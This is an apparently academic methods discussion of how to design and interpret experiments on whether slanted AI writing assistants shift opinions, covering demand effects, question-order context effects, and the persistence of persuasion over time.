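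In a Solomon design, researchers should likewise decide beforehand which row of the table is their main result, and report both rows whatever the test finds. The design is easy to run when the baseline comes weeks earlier. Everyone takes the same general survey, except that a random half get the question about standardized tests and the other half get one about, say, zoning rules. Both halves then have the same experience of an earlier survey and the same reasons to drop out.

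### What people do when they know the hypothesis

Participants can guess a study's purpose from the suggestions as well as from a baseline question. Random assignment does not remove this clue, because only the people with an assistant see the suggestions. If a participant notices that the software always praises standardized tests, concludes that the researchers want to hear praise, and gives it, the result looks exactly like an opinion shift. Using assistants with opposite slants does not solve this problem, since each would prompt its users to give answers that match its slant.

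In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told some participants the hypothesis to test how far people would oblige the researchers. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news items from different outlets. Some received only the instructions, some received a hint that the study was about the outlet's influence, and some were told explicitly that the researchers wanted to see whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In a later version, the researchers told some participants to expect this result and others to expect the opposite, and gave each group a plausible reason.

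The explicit statement raised the share of people who later picked the right hypothesis from a list by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. But it did not shift people's responses toward the hypothesis, and neither did the statements that pointed in opposite directions.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a bonus of $0.25 if their responses supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus moved responses toward the hypothesis in some experiments. In one about using force against a country developing nuclear weapons, the effect of describing the country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In samples from a survey company, the bonus had no detectable effect, perhaps because fewer of those people had taken in the hypothesis. So the null results partly reflect inattention. Inattention may protect an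 autocomplete experiment less, because people spend several minutes with the suggestions in front of them.

Another large set of tests, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), used 11 standard economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. The researchers told some participants, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more", and told others the same with "less". The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost nothing to 0.29 across tasks. A stronger version, which began "You will do us a favor if you" and then named the action the researchers wanted, moved the groups 0.6 standard deviations apart on average and more than one in the most sensitive task.

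People can change their behavior to suit researchers when asked to, but they do so much less when they only learn what the researchers expect. Answers to opinion questions might shift more than behavior in these games, because people lose nothing by ticking a different box.

Even modest compliance matters when the effect under study is small. Mummolo and Peterson's deliberately pessimistic estimate is that demand inflates a typical effect by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be about a quarter of a 0.45-point shift, like the one in the standardized-testing experiment, but half of a 0.24-point shift (about d = 0.2). The exposure effect is probably smaller than the total shift, so demand could account for a larger share of it.

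### Putting bounds on a demand effect

De Quidt and colleagues turned their statements into a method. Instead of hoping that participants have no idea what the researchers want, the researchers push everyone's idea of it in a known direction and calculate how far the result could move. In an autocomplete experiment, a line just before the opinion question could tell a random half of each group that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to be more favourable to standardized tests than they would normally be. The other half would read "less favourable". (This is not a lie. The researchers do expect each version to move answers in the direction it names.)

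The bounds come from the most and least flattering comparisons:

lowest effect = (assistant, told "less") − (no assistant, told "more")

highest effect = (assistant, told "more") − (no assistant, told "less")

Suppose the people with an assistant average 3.51 when told "more" and 3.39 when told "less", and the control group averages 3.05 and 2.95, respectively. Before adding the usual margin of error, the assistant's effect then lies between 3.39 − 3.05 = 0.34 and 3.51 − 2.95 = 0.56 points, and demand alone could not explain a shift of 0.34.

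The width of the bounds depends on how strongly people respond to the statements. If they responded as in the milder version of the games, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations would have bounds of about 0.07 and 0.33, both above zero. With the stronger version, the bounds would be −0.4 and 0.8, too wide to show even the direction of the shift. Researchers should therefore use the mildest statement that is still a clearer signal than anything participants could infer by themselves.

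That condition is harder to meet here than in a game about dividing money, because one sentence saying that the researchers expect less favourable answers has to outweigh twenty suggestions in praise of testing. The method also assumes that people on average do not defy the researchers. Some may, especially if the statement mentions AI and they want to show that it can't sway them. De Quidt and colleagues found that people mostly complied in their games, but an autocomplete study should check this by including a group that receives no statement, whose average should fall between those of the other two groups.

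Bounds are especially useful for the display-only design, in which writers see suggestions they can't accept. People may wonder why the tool shows text they can't use, and many will suspect that the study is about the text itself.

### What it means that only 14% guessed

Jakesch and colleagues argue that demand did not threaten their results. When they asked what the study was about, most participants thought it concerned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on people's opinions. (This 14% has nothing to do with the shift in recalled opinions, which happens to be the same number.)

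The arithmetic gives this some support. If 14% of the people with an assistant had produced the whole average shift of 0.2 standard deviations, each of them would have had to move by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large shift to make out of politeness. If each had moved by 0.5, they would still have produced about a third of the average shift.

But the 14% may be much too low. People who answer an open question about a study's purpose usually write down only one idea, even if they had several. When Mummolo and Peterson gave people a list of six or seven possible hypotheses, 33% of those who had received no hint picked the right one, though some of those were lucky guesses. Participants who want to be helpful may also not admit that they worked out the purpose.

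More importantly, people can try to please researchers without guessing the hypothesis, because they need only a hunch about which answer is welcome. A participant who wrongly thinks the study is a survey of opinions on social media may still notice that the software's suggestions favor social media, and give a more positive answer to please the researchers. The finding that most people called the suggestions balanced does not rule this out either, for the same reason that it does not show they missed the slant.

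The tests by Mummolo and Peterson show directly that people who learn a study's hypothesis mostly don't help to confirm it. This is a better defence of the 2023 experiment than its own 14% figure.

Researchers should not drop participants who guessed the study's purpose, because the treatment affects who guesses it. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem when testing whether perceptive participants behave differently. They classified people by whether they had guessed the purpose of one experiment, then looked at how the same people responded to the next.

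### Making the purpose harder to guess

Unrelated questions are the simplest disguise, and both the 2023 and 2026 studies used some form of delay or distraction before their main question. Such questions can hide which topic matters, but they do not seem to prevent the shrinkage that a same-session baseline causes. They need not harm the data. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five surveys with 15,159 people. A study with several topics can also hide which one matters by asking everyone about all of them, then randomly assigning each person one to write about.

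A more thorough disguise is to make the survey look like a separate study. Participants might first test a new writing tool and later receive an invitation to a general opinion survey. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on partisanship in which researchers went further, hiding the political cues in a paid copy-editing job and telling people that the text came from the website of a new software company.

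With these arrangements, regular participants may recognise the same research group behind both invitations, and people who skip the second survey leave gaps in the data. The arrangements also involve some deception, so researchers should tell participants afterwards how the two parts were connected and let them withdraw their answers. Mummolo and Peterson doubt that elaborate deception is usually necessary to prevent demand effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounding demand effects works well where doubts remain.

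Researchers can also measure behaviour. After writing about fracking, for instance, participants could divide a real two-dollar bonus between themselves, a group that campaigns against fracking and one that supports it. Pleasing the researchers would then cost them money. Some might still do it, since the participants whom de Quidt and colleagues asked for a favour were also playing for real money, and they changed their behaviour considerably. A donation also depends on generosity, and someone can come to think better of fracking without wanting to pay for it, so this measure is more useful alongside the survey question than in place of it. If the slanted assistant shifts both, politeness becomes a less likely explanation. A shift in the survey answers alone could reflect either politeness or an opinion too mild to spend money on.

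## Split ballots and question order

Survey researchers call it a context effect when what comes before a question influences the answer. The context is usually an earlier question, but Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, also count earlier tasks. Writing an essay with a slanted assistant is such a task, so the opinion shift measured in autocomplete experiments could be a context effect. Jakesch and colleagues interpreted the shift in their experiment as a sign that people's personal attitudes had changed.

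Researchers study context effects with split ballots, in which random parts of a sample get different versions of a questionnaire. If the versions differ only in question order, a difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the order.

### Two questions about reporters

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) summarises the best-known example, which dates from 1948. When pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home, 37% said yes. Among people who had first answered whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes. Hyman and Sheatsley published the result in 1950. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller but still large effect, with support rising from roughly half to nearly three-quarters.

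Nobody had given these people an argument or a fact. The usual explanation is that the question about American reporters made them think of fairness. After saying that Russia should admit American reporters, they found it hard to refuse Communist reporters the same right. People who were asked about Communist reporters first were more likely to answer based on their feelings about communism.

Stark and colleagues tested this explanation with two similar questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend on election campaigns. In 1947, support for spending by businesses had risen from 13% to 24% when the question about unions came first, and support for spending by unions had fallen from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first. If fairness is the cause, the order should matter only where people favour one of the two groups. In surveys from 2013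 to 2015, the order made no difference in the four samples where people rated unions and businesses about equally. In the seven samples where people preferred one group, the order changed the answers to at least one question.

A suggestion might likewise remind a writer of a principle they already accept but would not have applied to the issue. Their answer could then change a lot even though they learned nothing new.

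### Four steps in answering a question

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering an opinion question into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, combining these into a judgment, and choosing a response. A suggestion could influence any of these steps.

Context affects **interpretation** most when a question is vague or unfamiliar. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in Congress. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people took the bill for a measure against inflation. "Social media" is a familiar term but a broad one, covering both family photos and anonymous harassment. A writer who has just seen ten suggestions about keeping in touch with relatives may take it to mean mostly family contact, and so answer a slightly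 different question from the control group.

During **retrieval**, people rarely go through everything they believe about an issue. They draw disproportionately on what comes to mind easily, for instance because they thought about it recently. In another split ballot, people who had answered four questions about women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four questions about traditional values. A group that got neutral questions fell in between. Biased scanning, in which suggestions keep a writer's attention on one side of an issue, would affect retrieval. One writer told Bhat and colleagues, "I wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech' by myself."

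Tourangeau and Rasinski expect such effects mainly in people with mixed views. Someone whose beliefs all favour the same side will reach much the same answer whichever beliefs come to mind.

At the **judgment** step, context can change how much weight people give to each belief. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people watched about 40 minutes of television news with varying amounts of coverage of the energy crisis. The more energy stories they saw, the more closely their overall rating of President Carter matched their rating of his energy policy. The stories may also have affected retrieval, which is hard to separate from judgment in practice. Suggestions about teenagers' mental health could similarly lead a writer to judge social media mainly by its effect on teenagers, even if their beliefs about its other effects stay the same.

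Finally, people choose a **response** and may edit it. Some want to be consistent with the essay they have just written, which can happen even if they typed every word themselves. Others want to seem moderate and may pick "not sure" after arguing for one side for five minutes. Demand effects also arise at this step, because people who change an answer to please the researchers have already formed a different judgment.

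### Assimilation and contrast

Assimilation means an answer moves towards the earlier material, and contrast means it moves away. The average effect reported in every autocomplete experiment so far is assimilation. But contrast is common in surveys, and the same information can produce either effect.

Schwarz and Bohner (2001), in *The Construction of Attitudes*, explain the difference by how people use the information. Their example is Colin Powell, a widely respected American general. People who were first asked which party he had recently joined rated the Republican Party more favourably than people who were asked nothing about him. People who were first asked which party had offered to make him its presidential candidate, an offer he declined, rated it less favourably. In the first case, people included Powell in their picture of the party. In the second, they left him out and compared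 the rest of the party with him, which made it look worse.

More extreme suggestions could therefore backfire. A writer who reads that social media makes some teenagers lonely may add this to their picture of social media and judge it more harshly. If the suggestion is that social media has destroyed an entire generation, the writer may reject it as absurd, and their own complaints may seem minor by comparison.

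People can also discount information if they realise why it came to mind. Schwarz and Clore found that people judged their lives partly by their mood, which depends on the weather, but the effect disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude more generally that an obvious context may have little effect, or the opposite effect. Some writers notice the slant in AI suggestions. One told Bhat and colleagues that the suggestions were very positive and added, "I know not to use those".

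It is puzzling, then, that warnings about the assistant's bias did not reliably reduce the shift in the 2026 experiment with four topics. One possible reason is that an argument against the death penalty is still relevant to the issue even if a biased assistant suggested it. Sunshine, by contrast, has no bearing on whether a person's life is going well, so people can ignore it once they notice its influence.

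The direction of a context effect is hard to predict, even for simple questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski cite a survey in which fewer people called themselves "very happy" in general just after answering a question about their marriage. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, reports the opposite from another survey. Among people who rated their marriage as very happy, 56% said they were very happy in general if the marriage question came first, compared with 48% if it came second. Among people with less happy marriages, the figures were 12% and 9%.

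Conversational habits may explain some of these reversals. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and their marriages. When the survey presented the two questions as a pair, people tended to leave their marriage out of the general answer, seemingly because they assumed the researchers wanted to hear about the rest of their lives. An autocomplete survey could have the same problem if a question refers to the essay people wrote. A question that begins "Apart from what you wrote about" would exclude the essay explicitly, but a less explicit reference might have the same effect.

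Smith also shows that the effect of an earlier question often depends on how the person answered it. In one experiment, people said whether they agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, either before or after saying how much confidence they had in major companies. Among those who agreed, 12% had a great deal of confidence if the question about rich and poor came first, and 23% if it came second. Among those who disagreed, 39% did in either order. Smith found order effects concentrated among people who gave certain answers in eight of the ten experiments he examined. Suggestions may likewise have most of their effect on writers who agree with them. However, splitting writers by their reaction to the suggestions brings back the selection problem that affects comparisons of non-accepters with the control group.

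### How common order effects are

Researchers who check whole questionnaires find few order effects. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, gives random parts of its sample different sets of questions, so the same question often follows different ones. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, checked more than 500 variables and judged that 11 or 12 showed real context effects, averaging 7.5 percentage points. The largest effect was on trust in other people, which was 11 points lower after questions about crime control. Schuman and Presser had earlier checked 113 questions in a Detroit survey and found eight significant differences, only about two more than chance would produce. Smith concluded that unexpected context effects might occur in one of every 40 to 60 questions.

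Researchers often find order effects when they deliberately put related questions next to each other. In *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003) ran the same five question-order experiments in two surveys about privacy. In both surveys, changing the order significantly changed the answers in four of the five experiments.

A telephone survey described in *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* found context effects on three of four political issues. One was American aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Some people first answered questions about the Vietnam War, and others about Cuba. In Chicago surveys reported by Smith, among people who agreed strongly with the statements about Cuba, 58% supported the aid if the Cuba questions came first and 39% if the Vietnam questions did. Among people who agreed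 less, the figures were 26% and 17%.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of questions. Smith thinks that one in 40 to 60 is probably an underestimate, since the General Social Survey keeps questions on the same topic together in a fixed order. Context effects are most likely between closely related questions, and his comparison mostly left out such pairs. The higher rates are the better guide for an experiment in which people write about standardized tests and then answer a question about them.

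Smith also writes that questions tend to be vulnerable to context effects when they cover a wide range of memories, use ambiguous terms, or ask about something on which people have not yet formed a general opinion. "Is social media good for society?" seems to have all three features. Many people have already made up their minds about the death penalty, so a shift on that topic would be harder to dismiss as a context effect.

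That last point is uncertain. According to Schwarz and Bohner, the most thorough test of whether weak attitudes are more open to context effects covered more than a dozen experiments and found no support. The test measured the strength of attitudes in ways such as asking how important people considered an issue. Tourangeau and Rasinski's claim is slightly different because it concerns mixed views, and someone can care a great deal about social media and still hold beliefs on both sides.

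Researchers also disagree about how far context effects reach. Tourangeau and colleagues found that the order of their privacy questions did not affect answers to later attitude questions, and they call the impact "generally local". In the telephone survey, effects were especially strong when the related questions came in a block immediately before the target question. But Smith describes studies in which order effects persisted through a long series of unrelated questions with little or no weakening. A later analysis that combined such studies found that intervening questions do weaken the effects, and Smith suspects that the most durable effects were unusually strong to begin with. Writing with an assistant for several minutes may have a longer-lasting effect than answering one survey question, but nobody seems to have tested this.

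### Crossing exposure with question order

If context effects fade when people move on to other subjects, researchers can test for them by varying when they ask the opinion question. They first randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions. To isolate the effect of exposure, people should be able to see the suggestions but not accept them. The researchers then randomly split each group in half. One half answers the opinion question immediately after writing, and the other answers it after several minutes of questions about unrelated subjects, such as holidays and household chores.

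With invented averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers are closer to the assistant's side, the result might be:

| | Opinion question first | After unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| No suggestions shown | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the suggestions depends on the position of the question:

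(3.4 − 3.0) − (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

Three-quarters of the immediate shift has disappeared after a few minutes of unrelated questions. A lasting change in what people believe about the issue should not disappear so quickly, but a shift would be expected to fade this way if the suggestions mainly made some ideas easier to retrieve. Immediately after writing, those ideas dominate the sample of beliefs that people retrieve. After several minutes of thinking about other things, the ideas have lost much of this advantage, and people retrieve a sample closer to the one they would have retrieved without suggestions.

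The control group is needed in both positions because a question's position can affect everyone's answers. If tired people give lower ratings, for example, both groups might average 0.2 lower in the later position. The table would then show 2.9 and 2.8, still a difference of 0.1.

Temporarily accessible ideas are not the only explanation for an interaction like this:

- People may feel less pressure to match their essay once the survey has moved on. Jordan and colleagues found that intervening questions did not weaken the distortion caused by answering the same question twice, which counts a little against this explanation. But they did not test writing tasks.
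- A demand effect may also fade, if people gradually stop thinking about what the suggestions seemed to want from them.
- Careless answers could play a part, because people pay less attention late in a survey. If people who answer at random average 3.0, they would pull the exposed group towards 3.0 and leave the control group where it is. But three-quarters of the exposed group would have to answer at random to bring the average from 3.4 down to 3.1. If one in five did, it would fall only to 3.32.
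- People may simply forget a new argument. In that case the suggestion did more than make an old belief easier to retrieve, but its effect was still brief.

Researchers would also need far more participants to measure the interaction precisely than to measure the shift itself.

If the difference were 0.4 in both positions, the shift would have outlasted the unrelated questions. This would make a brief context effect less likely, but people could still be matching their answers to their essays or trying to please the researchers.

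The two existing experiments, the 2023 study and the 2026 study on standardized testing, resemble the right-hand column because both put some delay or distraction before the main question. The shifts they measured therefore persisted through at least that delay or distraction. Neither study is known to have compared delayed answers with immediate ones, so it is unclear how much of the shift had already faded.

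### Varying the wording and the questions in between

The order experiment can be extended to test some of these explanations.

Researchers could also vary what participants do between writing and answering the opinion question. In a study where the assistant favours standardized tests, a random third of both the exposed and control groups could answer unrelated questions after writing their essays. Another third could answer questions that bring the drawbacks of tests to mind, such as how much stress exams cause. The rest could do a wordless puzzle for the same length of time. If the suggestions work by making one side easier to retrieve, the questions about drawbacks should shrink the shift more than the unrelated questions do. They will probably make the control group more critical of tests too, so researchers need to compare the difference between the exposed and control groups across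 the three versions. The puzzle group would let researchers check whether time alone is enough for the shift to fade.

Researchers can also vary the direction of the wording. A random half of each group rates the statement "Standardized tests do more good than harm", and the other half rates "Standardized tests do more harm than good". Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and a helpful-seeming tool might make them more agreeable. If everyone rated the favourable statement, this extra agreement would look like a shift towards the assistant's side.

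Suppose the suggestions raise agreement with the favourable statement by 0.4 points and lower agreement with the unfavourable one by 0.1. If general agreeableness adds the same amount to both ratings, and opinion pushes them equally far in opposite directions, then:

opinion shift = (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25

change in agreeableness = (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15

An experiment using only the favourable statement would have shown a shift of 0.4. The statements should also avoid phrases from the suggestions, since people may agree with a statement partly because it sounds familiar.

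If the survey has several questions about the issue, their order should vary as well. In three of the experiments Smith examined, earlier questions affected only the first item of a later series. Questions about alienation, for instance, lowered confidence in the first of 13 institutions but had no significant effect on the other 12. If a survey asks a minor question about testing first, the effect might appear in the answers to that question and not in the answers to the main one.

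### What randomizing the order leaves in place

Randomizing the question order keeps any single order from determining the result, but answers still depend on context, and the average depends on how many people get each order. In the example, the shift was 0.4 when the question came first and 0.1 when it came later. With half of the people in each position, the average is 0.25, which matches neither. If the question had come first for only one person in ten, the same suggestions would have produced an average of 0.13. Researchers should therefore report the results for each position as well as the average.

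Shuffling the questions evens out their influence on one another, but it doesn't remove the influence of the writing task, because everybody writes before answering any of them. To learn whether writing itself changes the answers, researchers need a group that answers the survey without writing, or a baseline from before the session. In the 2026 experiment with four topics, the control group's average did not change, which suggests that writing alone had little effect there, unless shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

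Questions on topics that neither the suggestions nor the essay covered are a useful check. Someone who wrote about standardized tests could also answer a question about fracking or zoning rules. The suggestions should not change these answers. If they do, they may have affected people's mood, attention or general willingness to agree.

The topics need to be far enough from the essay's topic. Questions about women's rights affected answers about abortion, so suggestions about standardized tests could well affect answers about homework or university admissions. Researchers could include one topic close to the essay's and one distant from it. A shift on the close topic alone would suggest that the influence spreads through related ideas, while a similar shift on both would suggest a more general influence. However, finding no shift on the distant topic would not rule out a demand effect, because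 people who want to please the researchers have no reason to change their answers about an unrelated topic such as zoning.

In the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 participants each read five paragraphs in random order and rated their agreement with a political proposition before and after each one. Four paragraphs were political, and the fifth was about something irrelevant, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The ratings before and after the irrelevant paragraph showed how much people's answers changed when they had read nothing about the issue. An autocomplete experiment could measure the same thing by giving some writers suggestions unrelated to their topic, although suggestions that don't fit the sentence would be easier to ignore.

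### Are opinions stored or constructed?

Suppose an experiment finds the pattern in the example, and the 0.3 points come from temporarily accessible ideas. Whether the suggestions changed people's opinions by 0.4 points or by 0.1 then depends on what counts as an opinion.

The traditional view is that people store their attitudes in memory and look them up when asked, as if from a file drawer. If so, context effects are measurement errors. The stored attitude towards standardized tests would have changed by 0.1 at most, and the rest of the shift would be an error caused by asking at a bad time.

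Others argue that people construct an opinion from whatever comes to mind when they need one. If so, the 3.4 was a real opinion at that moment, and so was the 3.1 a few minutes later. There would be no context-free answer for the researchers to uncover, because the unrelated questions are also a context.

Tourangeau takes a position in between, arguing that people have a fairly stable store of beliefs and feelings about an issue but retrieve only some of these each time someone asks. On this view, the suggestions would have changed which beliefs people retrieved without changing the store.

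Many people give the same answer month after month, but Schwarz and Bohner, who favour the constructive view, argue that this is weak evidence for stored attitudes. People will also construct the same answer twice if the same things come to mind both times, and some information comes to mind in almost any context. People who often think about an issue have a lot of such information, so a few new arguments make little difference to their answers. This would also explain why strongly held attitudes are more stable and harder to shift by persuasion. Schwarz and Bohner concede that people store some judgments. For example, many of us remember that a film was boring but can't recall anything that happened in it.

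Both sides can account for the data in the survey by Stark and colleagues. Question order changed the level of support in many countries but hardly changed how the countries compared with one another. For each of the four questions, the correlation across countries between support when the question came first and support when it came second was between 0.91 and 0.99. This looks like evidence of something stable underneath the context effects. A defender of the constructive view could answer that the information that always comes to people's minds differs between countries.

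Schwarz and Bohner know of no data that settle the dispute. They add that the only context effects that bear on it are those on judgment, including the recall that feeds into judgment. If suggestions change what people take "social media" to mean, people are answering a different question, and if they edit an answer to please a researcher, they are misreporting their opinion. Neither counts as a change of opinion under any of these views, so misunderstanding and the wish to please a researcher are worth ruling out even for someone who believes that all opinions are constructed.

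Answering a survey question could also make a temporary shift in opinion last. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that people tend to remember a judgment they have made and use it again. A writer who answers 4 while the suggestions are fresh may later recall having favoured tests, even after forgetting why. A study that measures opinions again after a delay should therefore include people who did not answer the question immediately after writing.

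Which figure matters in practice often depends on when people act on their opinion. Someone who writes a post about a local school policy with a slanted assistant and then immediately signs a petition acts on whatever is in their mind at that moment. The relevant figure for that decision is 0.4, whether or not their underlying opinion changed. For a vote several months later, even 0.1 may be too high.

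## Measuring again after a delay

A survey taken minutes after writing cannot show whether a shift in opinion lasts. If a slanted assistant shifts answers by 0.4 points, the shift might disappear overnight or still be there a year later, and the immediate survey results would be the same either way. Researchers have to survey participants again later to find out.

Neither of the two main autocomplete studies did this. Jakesch and colleagues left persistence to future research. Dolan reports that the 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or whether repeated exposure would increase it. No later follow-up to either study seems to have come out. (The 2026 experiment with four topics did collect opinions weeks apart, but the gap came before the writing.)

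After the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues offered people who had taken part in it or its pilot studies $0.50 to read an explanation of the findings, and 1,469 did. Asking them one opinion question before the explanation would have given a first measure of whether the shift in opinion lasted.

### How long other persuasion lasts

In studies of other kinds of persuasion, the share of the effect that remains ranges from nearly all of it to very little.

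Conversations about conspiracy theories had the most durable effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that talked to the AI about something else. When participants rated their belief again after 10 days and after two months, it had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation.

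Effects on political opinions faded much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked for about nine minutes on average with chatbots that argued for one side of a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 people about the same policies again 5 to 10 months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

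The difference between conspiracy theories and policies may depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone who learns that a key piece of evidence was false may never hear anyone defend it again, while someone who has been persuaded to support a policy will keep hearing arguments against it. None of these studies tested this explanation, though.

Reading alone can also have a lasting effect. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes an experiment in which 3,567 people on Mechanical Turk read one of five opinion articles or none. The articles moved readers' views on the topics covered by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects persisted for at least a month.

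The effects of framing, or emphasising one aspect of an issue, can wear off sooner. In experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought more carefully about the messages gave more weight to the earlier one.

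A finding of "no significant fading" can also leave open the possibility of substantial fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, reports that the effect after 14 days was 1.02 times the immediate effect. But the effect was 0.187 points, and the confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of about 0.09, so the data are compatible with a loss of about half the effect.

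### Why glimpsed suggestions may fade faster

Someone who discusses an issue with a chatbot for ten minutes reads complete arguments and replies to them. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Autocomplete users see fragments, many for less than half a second.

A suggestion's influence might last for months if it contained an argument that the writer took in and found convincing. If the suggestion only kept the writer's mind on one side of the issue, its influence should weaken once they think about other things. Chong and Druckman's finding about careful thinkers also suggests that text people barely read will have short-lived effects.

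This link between careful thought and persistence is uncertain, however. The AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5% of theirs, even though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims than human messages did, which might have made its effect fade faster.

Writing could make a shift last longer, because people may remember having argued for a position. The closest comparison is *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), in which people wrote or debated from their own perspective or the opposite one. Two to six weeks later, their political positions were still shifted in the same direction, but by less than immediately after the task. Writing from the opposite perspective had also made people less hostile towards the other side, but this effect weakened.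 Autocomplete users may be more likely to infer an opinion from what they wrote, because they mostly think they are expressing their own views, whereas people in this study knew when they were arguing for a view they did not hold.

The advantage of one format over another may fade too. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who had discussed a misconception with an AI believed it less after 10 days than people who had read a textbook passage, but the gap narrowed over the following weeks. Autocomplete's advantage over a list of arguments in the standardized-testing experiment may not last either.

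Even if a moderate share of the 0.45-point shift in that experiment lasted, the remaining shift would be small. After a month, it would be 0.18 points if 40% remained and 0.06 points if 14% remained.

### Setting up the follow-up

Researchers should randomly assign each person a delay, such as one day, one week or four weeks, and use the same delays in the control group. News that changes everyone's opinion in the meantime will affect both groups equally. If researchers instead invite everyone at once and sort people by when they reply, the late repliers will include more busy or reluctant people, who may have reacted differently to the suggestions. For the same reason, researchers should group people by their assigned delay even if they answer a few days late.

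In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, everyone received the follow-up invitation in September, so the delay depended on which experiment a person had taken part in. It was about 10 months for two of the experiments on political attitudes and five for the other. These delays were long enough to show that an effect lasted, but differences between the experiments would distort any attempt to trace how it faded.

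The follow-up should look like an ordinary opinion survey on a dozen issues, with no mention of writing or AI. Coppock and colleagues asked everyone about the subjects of all five articles, so the questions did not reveal which article mattered. They also distracted a random half of the people who returned after 10 days, to check whether people were repeating remembered answers or guessing what the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by people telling researchers what they want to hear, so a long delay also gives some protection against this problem.

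Answering the opinion question straight after writing could itself make a temporary shift last. To test this, researchers should leave the question out of the first session for a random half of each group and ask those people only at the follow-up. Suppose that after a week the shift is 0.30 points among people who have answered before and 0.21 among those who have not. Everyday writing tools don't end with a survey, so 0.21 is the better estimate of the shift they would cause, and the other 0.09 points come from asking the question in the first session.

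Researchers also have to wait until after the last survey to explain the study, since telling people that the suggestions were slanted could change their answers. This delay leaves some participants with a shifted opinion for weeks, which is a reason to choose topics on which they won't soon have to make an important decision, and to send the explanation to everyone, including people who skipped the follow-up.

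### How a shift fades

A simple model of fading assumes that part of the shift lasts and that the rest shrinks by the same proportion each week:

s(t) = L + (S − L) exp(−t/k)

Here s(t) is the difference between the exposed and control groups t weeks after writing, S is the immediate shift, and L is the part that lasts. The number k sets the speed of fading: after k weeks, about 37% of the temporary part is left. Suppose that S = 0.40, L = 0.10 and k = 1 week. Then:

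s(1) = 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.368 = 0.21

s(4) = 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.018 = 0.105

The shift would still be 0.36 in a follow-up the next day. After a week, nearly half of the original shift would be gone, and after four weeks almost only the lasting part would remain.

Two measurements cannot determine S, L and k, because many different curves pass through the same two points. Suppose researchers find a shift of 0.40 immediately and 0.21 after a week. All of these curves fit:

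| Lasting part (L) | Speed of fading (k) | Shift after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 weeks | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 1 week | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 weeks | 0.20 |

The same data are compatible with a shift that will soon disappear and with one that will stay at half its original size.

With 250 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2, a third measurement would be too imprecise to answer the question, although exact measurements would answer it. Each estimated shift has a margin of error of about 0.21 points, which is more than the gap between any two values in the last column. Researchers who mainly want to know whether any shift lasts should therefore put most participants into a late follow-up rather than spread them over many delays.

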